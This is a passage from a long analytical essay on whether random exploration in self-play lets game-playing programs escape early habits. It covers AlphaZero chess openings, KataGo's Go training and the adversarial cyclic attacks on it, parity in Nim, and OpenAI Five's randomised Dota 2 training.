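The choice of training settings may also make the method look better than it is. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* acknowledges that its conclusions depend on settings that performed best in an earlier search, and it doesn't examine settings that produce much weaker programs. If some of those settings left the program stuck with bad openings, the search would probably have discarded them because the program played badly.

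### Human players began with one move

Human chess history looks more like a habit that players later outgrew. The same study compared AlphaZero's play with human games from a database going back to one played in Valencia in 1475. Nearly all the early games start with 1. e4. Between 1400 and 1800, the first move had an entropy of only 0.33 bits, about the same as if 94 games in 100 began with one move and the other six with one alternative. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy in top-level play had risen to 1.87 bits, as 1. d4 and later 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 became accepted.

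Andrei Kapishnikov, one of the study's lead authors, told ChessBase that everyone seemed to play 1. e4 in the 1500s and that alternatives emerged over centuries. AlphaZero, he said, tries every move and only later learns that many are poor.

Only 135 games represent the four centuries before 1800, and the researchers chose games by the highest-rated players for the period after 1970, so part of the change in human play may reflect who is in the sample. AlphaZero's final entropy is higher than the human figure, but it describes a prior that training noise has affected, while the human figure describes moves that people actually played. The difference therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero favors a wider range of moves.

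Earlier research cited by Lappo (2023) found that both social and individual factors influence people's choice of first move. People didn't widen their choice by adding random moves. Fashion can also narrow it. By 2014 the King's Gambit and the Vienna Game, both once popular after 1. e4 e5, had nearly disappeared, according to *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* (2014).

The most instructive human case is the Berlin Defence, the reply 3...Nf6 to the Ruy Lopez. For a long time experts considered it slightly worse for Black than the usual 3...a6, but it became fashionable after Kramnik championed it at the highest level. Players had known the move all along, but according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, they took time to appreciate its benefits and work out how to play the resulting positions. So trying the move hadn't been enough to show its worth, and more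 random trials by players who didn't know how to play those positions would probably have confirmed the old opinion.

Neither history directly tests the optimist's claim. AlphaZero explored randomly but had no convention to escape, whereas people escaped one through study and imitation.

### Four runs and two replies to the Ruy Lopez

In the first section, a blog reader asked whether several training runs of AlphaZero would take different courses. Results from the same Ruy Lopez position partly answer this. The table shows the prior that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports for three black replies after a million training steps in each of four runs.

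| Run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on the Berlin and two on 3...a6, and none ended up near an even split. All four runs give 3...Bc5 about 1 per cent and the other 27 legal moves about 5 per cent combined. So it seems that the game itself narrowed the choice to two replies, and chance determined which one each run came to prefer. ChessBase concluded that there is no "unique" good chess player.

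The researchers say there isn't a major theoretical difference between the two replies, so this looks like the harmless situation from the first section, except that each network presumably rated its own habitual reply slightly higher. If a network had rated the two replies exactly equal, the noise would slowly have brought their priors together, but the priors stayed far apart. A reply with a prior of 2 per cent, for example, would have received about 3 per cent of the visits on average, and the network would have learned the higher figure.

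Under the search rule, a gap of less than 0.02 in estimated value, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, is enough to produce the split in all four runs. This is a rough calculation from the published settings, and the study doesn't report the value estimates. If it is right, two networks rate the Berlin higher and two rate 3...a6 higher, so at least two of them have the order wrong. If the real gap is about the size of the estimated one, the mistake would lose Black less than two points in a hundred games.

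Uneven practice is one likely reason for such a mistake. A network that has answered with 3...a6 for hundreds of thousands of steps has trained more on the resulting positions than on those of the Berlin, and may play them slightly better. This is the effect described in the sceptic's second premise, but here it is too small to do much harm.

Correcting such a small error would take many games. If single results typically differ from the average by 0.4, detecting a gap of 0.015 with reasonable confidence takes nearly 6,000 games with each reply. In these runs, the network learned from the latest million positions, or roughly 33,000 games at 30 positions each, far fewer than the million games in the pseudocode. Even if all 33,000 had been Ruy Lopez games, a reply with a 2 per cent share would have come up in fewer than 700. This isn't a strict limit, because the network retains something from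 older games, but it may explain why near-ties can stay unresolved.

The training schedule makes late corrections even harder. DeepMind cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, by a factor of ten four times, so from step 700,000 it was one ten-thousandth of its initial value. A preference that lasted until then was unlikely to change much in the remaining 300,000 steps, regardless of the results of the games.

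A recent experiment with a different program illustrates how hard it is to rank openings of similar strength. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, had weakened versions of Stockfish play 290 games with each of ten first moves at each of three strength settings. The top-scoring first move was 1. e4 at the lowest setting, 1. d4 at the middle one and 1. Nf3 at the highest, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the differences between openings depended on strength. In simulations where the true win rates of ten openings had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the leader after 290 games per opening was the best opening only about 44 per cent of the time. The same number of games was enough to show a larger difference clearly in Connect Four, where the centre is the only first move that wins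 with perfect play and had an advantage of 22.5 points.

These results fit the view that self-play removes bad moves and leaves the choice between nearly equal ones to chance, but the evidence is thin. Four runs are enough to show that chance matters here, but not to estimate how often runs would settle on each reply. It is also hard to generalize from one position with two good replies to positions where the second-best reply is clearly worse. To show that chance can do harm, researchers would have to find a position where some runs settle on a weaker move than others do.

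The table also shows the policy network's priors, while AlphaZero uses search to choose its moves. Zahavy and colleagues note that a version that follows only the policy network is about 1,000 points weaker than the full program on the Elo scale of chess strength, which is a very large gap. A long search could overrule the priors and make two runs' moves more alike or less alike.

Some evidence suggests that runs agree on more basic matters. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tested a second run for human chess concepts such as threats and king safety, and found that they emerged in much the same way as in the first. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a cooperative card game, where five runs agreed on common conventions and differed mainly in rare ones.

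### A team of AlphaZeros with different openings

A run that settles on one set of habits may miss good play that a run with other habits would find. Zahavy and colleagues tested this by training ten AlphaZero players inside a single network, with an extra input to identify the player. Player 0 is rewarded only for winning. The other nine also earn a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. The bonus shrinks as two players grow apart and becomes a penalty if they differ too much, to discourage absurd moves made only to be different.

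The ten players developed different openings. The researchers had each one choose a move in 3,233 known opening positions. With 400 simulations per move, the number used in training, the players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position. They chose 1.26 with a single simulation and 1.65 with 100,000. The longest search therefore removed some, but not all, of the disagreement seen at 400 simulations.

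The researchers then matched the team against an ordinary AlphaZero that had trained on the same number of games. To reduce the number of draws, grandmaster Matthew Sadler picked 74 starting positions that gave one side a strong advantage. Each side used 400 simulations per move, and the researchers repeated the games 500 times with different random numbers. Player 0 scored 54.25 per cent, an advantage of about 30 Elo. When the researchers instead chose a player for each opening based on results there in the other repetitions, the team scored 57.18 per cent, an advantage of about 50 Elo.

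Only about 20 of the 50 Elo came from matching players to openings. The other 30 came from player 0, which had the same training objective as ordinary AlphaZero but trained alongside a more varied group of players. Different players did best in different openings. Player 0 was excellent in one variation of the Benoni Defence and poor in the Blumenfeld Gambit. It was the strongest player overall but wasn't the best in any single opening. In one line of the French Defence, all ten players did about equally well.

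This result counts against the optimistic view, because ordinary AlphaZero had noise, random move choice and the same number of games, yet it scored lower than the more varied team. But the match used very short searches and lopsided positions that a strong program would normally avoid. Each system was also trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The 50 Elo gap is therefore weak evidence about the openings that AlphaZero normally chooses.

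Chess puzzles provide stronger evidence of blind spots. Zahavy and colleagues trained three smaller versions of ordinary AlphaZero that differed only in their random seed. In each of five puzzle collections, choosing among the three versions' answers solved more puzzles than relying on one version. The seed therefore affected more than the choice between equally good moves, since one run could find a correct move that another missed.

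The researchers also examined why AlphaZero fails such puzzles. In a set of 53 positions that people can solve but chess programs misjudge, the smaller AlphaZero solved 3.64 per cent. When the researchers started some of its training games from those positions, without giving it the answers, its score rose to 96.23 per cent. On a second set of long puzzles, its score rose from 11.76 to 76.47 per cent, and then to 94.11 per cent when they added intermediate positions and more random move choice. Evidently the learning method could handle these positions once training included them, but ordinary self-play, despite its random moves, had given the program too little experience of them. Training on some positions of this kind helped with closely related ones, but the program did poorly when trained on one famous example and tested on another.

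Leela Chess Zero has a similar weakness. Grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several of its networks on fortresses, positions where the weaker side can draw because the stronger side can't break through. Zahavy and colleagues recount that even the best network failed on some of them after a million simulations, often because the search had barely explored the right move. In other cases the program chose the right move but misjudged the position. Making it explore more improved its results.

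## Go: strategies that randomised self-play missed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point next to it (its liberties). Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. As in chess, the rules decide who wins, which gives self-play an outside reward. But Go has about 250 legal moves a turn, so random choice covers much less of the game than it does in chess.

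### AlphaGo Zero in the corners

Most games begin in the corners, where human players have worked out standard sequences called joseki. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, began with random moves and passed human strength after a couple of days and five million games. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, list some of what it learned, including common joseki and then new ones. It later preferred some of its own variations to the human sequences. DeepMind (2017) said the program gathered thousands of years of human knowledge in days and added discoveries of its own. As with the French Defence in chess, the program adopted a human line and later favoured others, which is what the optimist would expect.

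Ladders, the long chases from the forum thread in the first section, are among the first things people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. David Wu designed his program KataGo so that its network's input marks every stone a ladder can capture, instead of leaving ladders to self-play.

### A longer trial for neglected moves

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo overtook Facebook's program ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo uses the same 25 per cent share of Dirichlet noise as AlphaZero. In informal tests, however, Wu noticed that when noise led the search to a good move, the move sometimes received a low first evaluation, and the search dropped it before exploring it far enough to show why it was good. He made three changes to address this.

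The first concerns how the search scores moves it hasn't tried. AlphaZero's pseudocode scores them as zero, which probably means a loss. KataGo instead scores untried moves at the root of a noisy search as equal to the current position, so even a little noise can be enough for the search to try one.

Next, once a move has had one visit, KataGo guarantees it a minimum number, which Wu calls forced playouts:

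minimum visits = √(2 × P × N)

P is the move's prior after noise, and N is the number of visits to all moves so far. Suppose noise raises a move's prior to 5 per cent, but the network's estimate of its winning chances is 40 percentage points below the favourite's. In a search of 1,000 simulations, the ordinary selection rule would give the move about 2 visits, while the formula guarantees 10. Because of the square root, the guaranteed share of visits shrinks as the search goes on, from about 3 per cent after 100 simulations to 1 per cent after 1,000.

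The last change, policy target pruning, happens after the search. KataGo subtracts forced visits from every move except the most-visited one, stopping before the selection rule would have preferred the reduced move to the most-visited one. It also removes any move left with a single visit. In the example, 8 of the 10 visits are removed. If the extra visits had uncovered a strong continuation, the move would have kept them because its average value would have risen.

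In AlphaZero, the noise leaves a neglected move with a small prior, most of which KataGo's pruning removes. KataGo also samples its game moves from the pruned visits, so a move that still looks bad after 10 visits is rarely played. Forced playouts therefore make the search examine neglected moves more deeply, but they don't produce more finished games containing those moves. They help when a few extra visits are enough to correct the initial low estimate, but not when the network also misjudges later positions, because the extra visits then repeat the error.

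Wu left both forced playouts and pruning out of a two-day training run. The resulting program was 53 Elo weaker, and he estimates it would have needed 1.25 times as much training to catch up. Trudeau and Bowling later added both techniques to Go-Exploit, their method of starting games from stored positions, and it learned even more efficiently. Both experiments measured playing strength, so they don't show whether a network unlearned a bad habit.

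KataGo explores less than AlphaZero in one respect. On three turns out of four, it runs a short search without noise and doesn't train its policy on the result. This lets it finish more games, which provides more outcomes for training its value estimate.

### Unusual openings and detours

KataGo also varies the positions its training games reach. On a full-sized board, it samples about the first 14 moves from the policy, without any search. These openings differ from one another, but they consist mostly of moves to which the policy already gives high probability.

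In 2.5 per cent of positions, KataGo tries an alternative move, usually also drawn from the policy. Only one in twenty of these alternatives is chosen uniformly at random from all legal moves, or one position in 800. The program then searches the new position and trains on the search's estimate of who is winning, without playing the game out.

In one game in twenty, KataGo plays a more unusual opening. After about nine moves on average, it picks between 3 and 10 moves at random, evaluates each once with the network and plays the one with the highest estimated value. It then adjusts the komi, the points that White receives for moving second, to make the game fair again, and plays to the end. These games show how some odd moves actually turn out, but KataGo will usually pass over a good move that the network badly underrates, because another candidate will have a higher estimate.

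Wu expected this variety to have little effect on strength. He wanted KataGo to help amateurs analyse their own games, which contain mistakes that two copies of KataGo would never make.

### The Flying Dagger

All of these methods failed on one joseki, the Flying Dagger, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It follows from the early 3-3 invasion that the forum posters had wondered about. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that some of its lines are very hard for programs that train without aid, or "outright blind spots".

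The help came from people, who chose positions for KataGo to study. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, some later networks trained with 5 to 10 per cent outside data, which supplied starting positions and "hints" for their self-play games. A hint is a surprising move that may be good, and KataGo makes sure to add noise to that move and search it more deeply. The games are still self-play, and nobody tells the network that the move is right, but KataGo no longer has to rely on luck to try it.

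The developers hoped for a better understanding of the Flying Dagger, but warned that the networks might be slightly weaker against similar networks, because they had spent effort on shapes that rarely arise in those games. According to KataGo's training history, its 40-block network was at 1,687 Elo on day 117, when outside data was added, and at 1,690 four weeks later. It had gained 74 Elo in the three weeks before day 117. Progress may have been slowing anyway, and the history reports "mixed results".

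Wu's team went much further in another project. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, about 70 per cent of the training games started from a single famous problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120, mostly from positions within earlier human solutions. The team wasn't sure at first that a program could learn the problem at all, because it combined large-scale fighting with unusual shapes, two known weaknesses of Go programs.

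### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

People can only add positions they know about. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for unknown weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, with a network, a tree search and no human games. But it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and trained only on its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo that didn't search. Whenever it won often enough, they switched its opponent to a later version or one with more search.

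The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open and trained a second adversary, which found the cyclic attack. In this attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

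The adversary searched 600 positions per move. The table shows its results against KataGo, without the rule against early passing, at different amounts of search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. More search helps, but not nearly enough, because the search relies on the same value estimates that are wrong about the ring.

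Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet human amateurs beat the adversary. According to the theory in the first section, self-play should converge to an equilibrium in games like this. No opponent could beat KataGo so reliably if it were at an equilibrium, so KataGo wasn't close to one despite all its training.

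### Why self-play didn't find the ring

Both players in KataGo's training games share one network. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. Bill Spight suspected that Leela Zero had trouble with ladders for the same reason.

Noise would have to break the deadlock, but it is poorly suited to finding this attack, which takes many moves that each look wasted until the ring is nearly captured. The attack is like the four-move plan in the chess example, but longer. Forced playouts don't help much, since 10 visits to the first move of the attack would all end in positions that the network misevaluates in the same way. The adversary escaped the deadlock because it had its own network, whose value estimates were learned from games that KataGo actually lost.

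The flaw also seems to have arisen early in training. Wang and colleagues tried their attack, without retraining it, on earlier versions of KataGo playing without search. It worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier one. If the attack exploits the same mistake in the quarter-trained and final versions, that mistake survived about three-quarters of the training run even though self-play included exploration. That would make it a better example of a lasting early consensus than anything in AlphaZero's chess openings.

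Whether self-play caused the mistake is harder to establish. KataGo's developer suggested another possible cause, the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but it lost 78 per cent of its games to a cyclic adversary adapted to it, even when using 65,536 visits per move.

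With convolution largely ruled out, the researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause. They suggest that an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck. They don't exclude a weakness of deep learning in general, and no experiment has yet compared self-play with another training method while keeping everything else the same.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

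In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later versions of KataGo. They also tried their own repair, in which KataGo and the adversary took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds. In KataGo's turns, 18 per cent of its games were against the latest adversary.

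The table shows how new or retrained adversaries did against the repaired programs.

| Repaired program | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
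| May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the arms race | Cyclic, last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After the arms race | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After the arms race | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary rarely won once the repaired program searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attack had won nearly every game against the unrepaired program at that level. But no repair stopped every new attack, and a human expert could carry out several of them by hand.

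In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently counting on recapturing one, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, calls the mistake inexplicable. KataGo's network even receives a marker for moves that this rule makes illegal.

The sceptic's explanation, a shortage of trials, can account for KataGo's original weakness but fits its later losses less well. By the end of the arms race, KataGo had trained against a great many rings. It learned to beat each adversary, usually in more than 95 per cent of games, and then lost to a ring of a different size or with different stones inside. Those differences hardly matter to a human player, because the defence is always to capture the stones inside the ring first, but KataGo seems to have learned the particular shapes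 without this general idea.

Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think a way of producing varied attacks with less computation might still close the gap.

Changing the network's architecture hasn't clearly solved the problem either. Tseng and colleagues cite another group's network that combined convolution with a transformer, which was more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo's training run switched its self-play to transformers in August 2026. The run's log shows gains in strength but includes no test against cyclic attacks.

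### Nim, where trying the right move teaches little

In Nim, a much simpler game, more exploration may not help at all. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The complete winning rule depends on how many ones are in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary. If any count is odd, the player to move can win by making them all even; otherwise, that player loses against perfect play.

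With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column contains a single 1, so the player to move can win. The only winning move among the 12 legal ones is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim and found that they fail as the board grows. Adjusting the training settings made little difference. The difficulty is parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. A chess player who is a rook ahead will usually win wherever the pawns are, but Nim has no such partial clue, because changing one heap by a single counter can turn a lost position into a won one.

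Suppose the network can't learn the rule and rates every position on a large board as even. The search then finds no move better than another and divides its visits according to the priors and the noise. The network trains on those visits and learns nothing about winning. If noise picks the one winning move, the player must still find the right move on every later turn. It won't, so the result is close to a coin toss, and trying the winning move a thousand more times wouldn't teach the network that it wins.

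Near the end of the game, the search can reach the last counter and get exact answers. A small board has few enough positions for the network to memorise these answers and work backwards from them, but on a large board it would have to generalise, which requires the parity rule. Zhou and Riis add that even slight noise can disrupt the feedback such a program uses to improve, so random moves may do harm as well.

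In Go, whether the final margin before komi is odd or even usually depends only on the board size. Wu gave KataGo's network this parity as an input because it is very hard for a network to learn on its own, though he thought leaving it out would barely affect strength.

Researchers can distinguish a failure of this kind from a lack of trials by removing self-play from the experiment. They train the same network directly on many varied positions labelled with the correct answers, then test it on positions it hasn't seen. If it still fails, more exploration would not have helped. If it succeeds, the network is able to learn the rule, and the fault lies in the positions or results that self-play provided. Zhou and Riis ran controlled experiments to separate the two causes in Nim. They concluded that the problem goes beyond parity, because the network's difficulties and those of self-play make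 each other worse.

AlphaZero's chess puzzles give the opposite result on this test, because starting some training games from those positions was enough for it to solve most of them. The result for KataGo's rings is in between, because with practice KataGo learned to defend against each attack but not the next one.

### Do the gaps matter against ordinary opponents?

An optimist could accept these findings about KataGo but argue that the gaps only involve very unusual positions. Professionals and amateurs had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their adversary did. Closing the gap may also weaken ordinary play. After nine rounds of the arms race, the repaired KataGo lost 66 per cent of its games to the unrepaired version. Ignoring rings could be a sensible use of limited training for a program that only has to win normal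 games.

But the positions were rare because of who was playing, and they stopped being rare once people knew about the ring. One of the researchers learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 per cent of games on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

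Ratings don't settle the question either, since programs often earn them by playing closely related programs. According to KataGo's training site, its ratings may be slightly inflated because its networks play only one another.

Some of the gaps are in ordinary positions, such as those in the Flying Dagger, a sequence that strong players use. Even on a 9x9 board, the main KataGo networks misjudged whole families of positions so badly that the developers trained a separate network on them, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. That network helped produce a published collection of analysed openings. When KataGo's developers extended the collection in February 2026, they corrected further blind spots, and the assessment of some lines only a few moves into the game changed from a draw to a win or a loss. On an 8x8 board, the program can search millions of positions in one sharp opening and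 still get some of its branches wrong, according to KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries*.

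## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: when random actions were not enough

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Three roads, called lanes, connect the two bases, and much of the fighting takes place along them. OpenAI's program for the full game, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it chose an action for each hero about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, compared with 80 moves in a typical chess game and 150 in a typical Go game.

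The rules decide who wins, so self-play has an outside reward here too. But a strategy in Dota 2 lasts for minutes, and one unusual action hardly changes it. OpenAI Five also had no tree search, so it could learn only from what happened in the games it played. In AlphaZero, noise only has to make the search examine a move.

### Why single random actions rarely add up

Suppose a hero habitually walks to the top lane, but the bottom lane, 20 seconds away, would be better. At 7.5 actions a second, the walk takes 150 actions. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of being a step towards the bottom lane and is otherwise a step towards the top, the chance that at least half the steps are towards the bottom lane is less than one in 10³³. If the hero instead picked its lane at random once, at the start of the game, with the same odds, it would go to the bottom lane in one game out of ten. The gap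 is enormous, although this is only a rough model because a real policy reacts to where the hero already is.

OpenAI Five chose each action at random according to the policy's probabilities. Training added a bonus for high entropy, which kept those probabilities from concentrating on a few actions too soon. Berner and colleagues compared several sizes of bonus early in training and found that their usual setting worked best. Removing the bonus slowed learning without stopping it, and a much larger one made play too random. So the developers couldn't get more exploration just by making individual actions more random.

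Reaching an unfamiliar strategy is also not enough if the agent plays it badly. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to build and use ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them naively, its results get worse, which would reinforce its preference for ground units. To learn how useful aircraft can be, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of thousands of steps to build them and use them well, which undirected exploration is very unlikely to produce.

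### Randomising the game instead of the actions

OpenAI first met this problem with a simpler program that played one hero against one opponent. OpenAI reports that in March 2017 the agent could beat scripted programs but got confused against people. The developers then varied the units' health, speed and starting level between training games, and the agent began to beat humans. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, the developers increased the variation and he started to lose.

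This kind of variation can expose an agent to different strategies because it lasts the whole game. A hero with extra health can survive an attack that would normally fail, and a slow hero can't rely on running away. The policy may then have to practise a style of play it would otherwise abandon after a few seconds.

OpenAI said the purpose was "to force exploration in strategy space", but its evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and other things were changing at the same time. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) credits the program's progress that summer to new features, better algorithms and larger scale. The technique may also have helped for another reason. Sahni (2018) identifies it as domain randomisation, which developers use to make networks cope with conditions they haven't met before. An agent confused by people may have needed practice in odd situations more than it needed to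 escape a bad habit.

The variation didn't cover everything. The developers had approved a few dozen item builds, or lists of items for a hero to buy. In August 2017 a professional player, Pajkatt, beat the bot with a build that wasn't among them, which included buying a magic wand early. The bot had never faced an early wand, and more random actions during training wouldn't have helped, because neither copy could buy one early. The developers added the build to the training games. Visitors to a tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three more kinds of exploit. In one, the player lured dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell.

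Self-play did correct another odd habit by itself. Two days after Pajkatt's win, a new version of the bot kept losing a lot of health at the start of the game because it was baiting its opponent, another copy of itself, into attacking too aggressively. With further training, the bot learned to counter the bait. The optimistic argument should work best in cases like this, because one player could gain by countering the bait even if the other player changed nothing.

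### Roshan and the three lanes

For the full game, OpenAI varied several things at once:

| What varied in training | How |
|---|---|
| Heroes' starting condition | Random changes to level, experience, gold, armour, speed and other attributes |
| Line-ups | Random teams from the pool of available heroes |
| Purchases | Scripted builds with some items swapped, added or removed |
| Lanes | A random subset of lanes for each hero, with a penalty for leaving them until a randomly chosen time |
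| Roshan's health | Anywhere from zero to the normal amount |

Roshan is a powerful monster that belongs to neither team and stays in one place on the map. Early in training, the agents had no chance against it. Berner and colleagues explain that by the time the agents were strong enough to win, they would already have learned never to go near it. Unlike most examples of early consensus, avoiding Roshan would have been correct at first and become a mistake only as the agents improved.

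With Roshan's health randomised, even weak agents sometimes met a Roshan that they could kill. If its health was drawn uniformly, Roshan would start one game in twenty with no more than 5 per cent of its full health. The agents could learn from such games that killing it was worthwhile, and then take on healthier versions as they got stronger. A team member gave the same explanation in April 2019, in a Reddit Q&A hosted by nadipity, one of the developers. OpenAI had added Roshan to the game in July 2018 and attributed the agents' new skills to "new features and randomizations". Berner and colleagues report no run in which Roshan always had full health, so it's unclear how much longer the agents would have taken to learn to kill it without randomised health.

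The developers do report such a comparison for lanes. At one stage the agents moved down a single lane in a group of five and fought anyone they met. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The developers introduced lane assignments to break the habit, but in a later test the assignments provided little benefit. Either the agents could learn to spread out through ordinary training, or the other randomisations were enough. The finished program still typically fought in large groups, and it kept many of the characteristics it had learned early on.

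The developers' other impressions are mixed. One of them said in nadipity's session that the agents had learned to move heroes around the map early in the game more easily than the team expected, even though this immediately loses them reward. But the agents stayed poor at placing wards, which reveal hidden parts of the map, and they never learned to destroy the enemy's melee barracks instead of its ranged barracks. The barracks choice might be a bad habit that survived ten months of training, but the developer added that bugs could explain some of these failures and that there was a small chance the team was wrong about which barracks to destroy.

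### Judging heroes by assigning them at random

Before a normal game of Dota 2, the teams take turns choosing heroes from a pool of 117. OpenAI Five could play 17 of them, and it never learned to choose among them. In every training game, each team received five heroes at random, so each hero had a 5 in 17 chance of being on a given team.

If the agents had chosen their own heroes, they might have stopped picking a hero that lost its first games. They would have picked it less often, practiced less with it and kept losing when they did pick it. Random assignment breaks this cycle because a hero gets the same number of games however badly it has done. Each hero also plays whole games with many different teammates, which gives a hero that depends on particular partners a chance to win.

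In June 2018, the developers added an output to the network that predicted the probability of winning (OpenAI, 2018). They wanted to inspect the network's predictions, and realised only later that the output could help to choose heroes. In the last segment of a training game, the target for this prediction was the result, 1 or 0. In earlier segments, each about 30 seconds long, the target was the network's own prediction at the end of the segment, so information about the result gradually spread back to the start of the game. On the first frame, games differ mainly in which heroes are on each team, so the prediction on that frame serves as a rating of the line-ups.

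There are 6,188 ways to choose five heroes from 17, and 792 ways to choose the opposing five from the remaining 12:

6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

OpenAI could compute the prediction for all of them in advance. During the draft, a program picked the hero with the best predicted result, assuming the opponent always made the most damaging reply. Irpan, a researcher who wrote about the match against the world champions, pointed out that this wouldn't work with all 117 heroes in the game, which allow about 22 quadrillion line-ups.

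OpenAI publicly tested an earlier version of the method in August 2018, with 18 heroes and about 11 million match-ups. According to OpenAI, the system gave itself a 95 per cent chance of winning after the first draft, which human observers had thought was about even, and it won in under 22 minutes. It gave itself a 76.2 per cent chance in the second game and won again. For the third, the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for the system, which gave itself a 2.9 per cent chance and lost. All three results fit the predictions, but three games are too few to tell whether the percentages were accurate. Later that month, the system lost two games against stronger professionals at Dota 2's main tournament. A third party supplied the line-ups there, but *The International 2018* (OpenAI, 2018) notes that OpenAI had also removed another major restriction on the game, so the losses can't show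 how much the draft mattered.

The predictions also describe games in which OpenAI Five plays both sides. Berner and colleagues give the example of Earthshaker, a hero that human players value more highly than the system did. The agents had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, one of Earthshaker's abilities, and so did worse with the hero in training. Avoiding Earthshaker was sensible for these agents, but it was a poor guide to what skilled players could do with the hero. Random assignment had made the agents play Earthshaker many times, but they still hadn't learned to play it well.

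More games might not have helped either. A participant in nadipity's session said the agents couldn't see where a Fissure was and noticed it only when it blocked their path. A developer agreed that the program's inputs left out some of what was happening in the game. If that caused Earthshaker's low rating, the agents needed better information rather than more exploration.

Practice affected the ratings in other ways too. OpenAI tried to add heroes to the original pool, but nadipity reported that some of the additions never became as competitive as the original set. A prediction made at that point would partly have reflected how long the agents had trained with each hero. Another developer said that OpenAI Five greatly undervalued attacking human teams with all five heroes, because it had only tried this against copies of itself, which defended much better.

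### Old opponents and the order of training

OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games against its current version and 20 per cent against past versions. The developers saved a new version every ten rounds of training and gave each one a score that determined how often it appeared as an opponent. Whenever the current agent beat a past version, that version's score fell, so versions that were easy to beat appeared less and less often.

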